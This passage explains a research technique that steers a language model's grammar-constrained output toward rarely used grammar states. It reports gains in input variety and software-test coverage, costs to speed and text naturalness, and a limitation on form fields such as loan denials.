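Steering reached much more of every grammar but didn't always make the content more varied. The email addresses used five times as many states, but their variety score hardly changed. Raising the temperature was a poor substitute, since at 1.5 the ordinary method still reached only 23.3% of the states in the email grammar.

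The method is most clearly useful for testing software, where unusual but valid inputs can expose bugs. For example, ordinary decoding never produced an email address with a quoted user name, although the grammar allowed it. When Luan and colleagues fed the outputs to a program that checks email addresses, steering raised branch coverage (the share of the code's branches that ran) from 46.2% to 59.1%. For a program that handles web colors, coverage rose from 78.0% to 83.2%.

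Generation ran at about 89% of its usual speed. The loss of quality was more serious for ordinary prose. With the grammar that allowed almost any text, perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is to another model, rose from 54.6 to 138.0. Luan and colleagues consider this a good balance between variety and quality, but the increase suggests that the text became much less natural.

Steering by grammar also can't detect variety in meaning. In a plain free-text field, the automaton stays in the same state whether the model writes "oak" or "maple", so the counts favor neither. In a field with a fixed list of options, each option has its own path, so the software would favor those used least. On a loan form, that could push the model toward a rarely used reason for denial even if that reason had nothing to do with the applicant.
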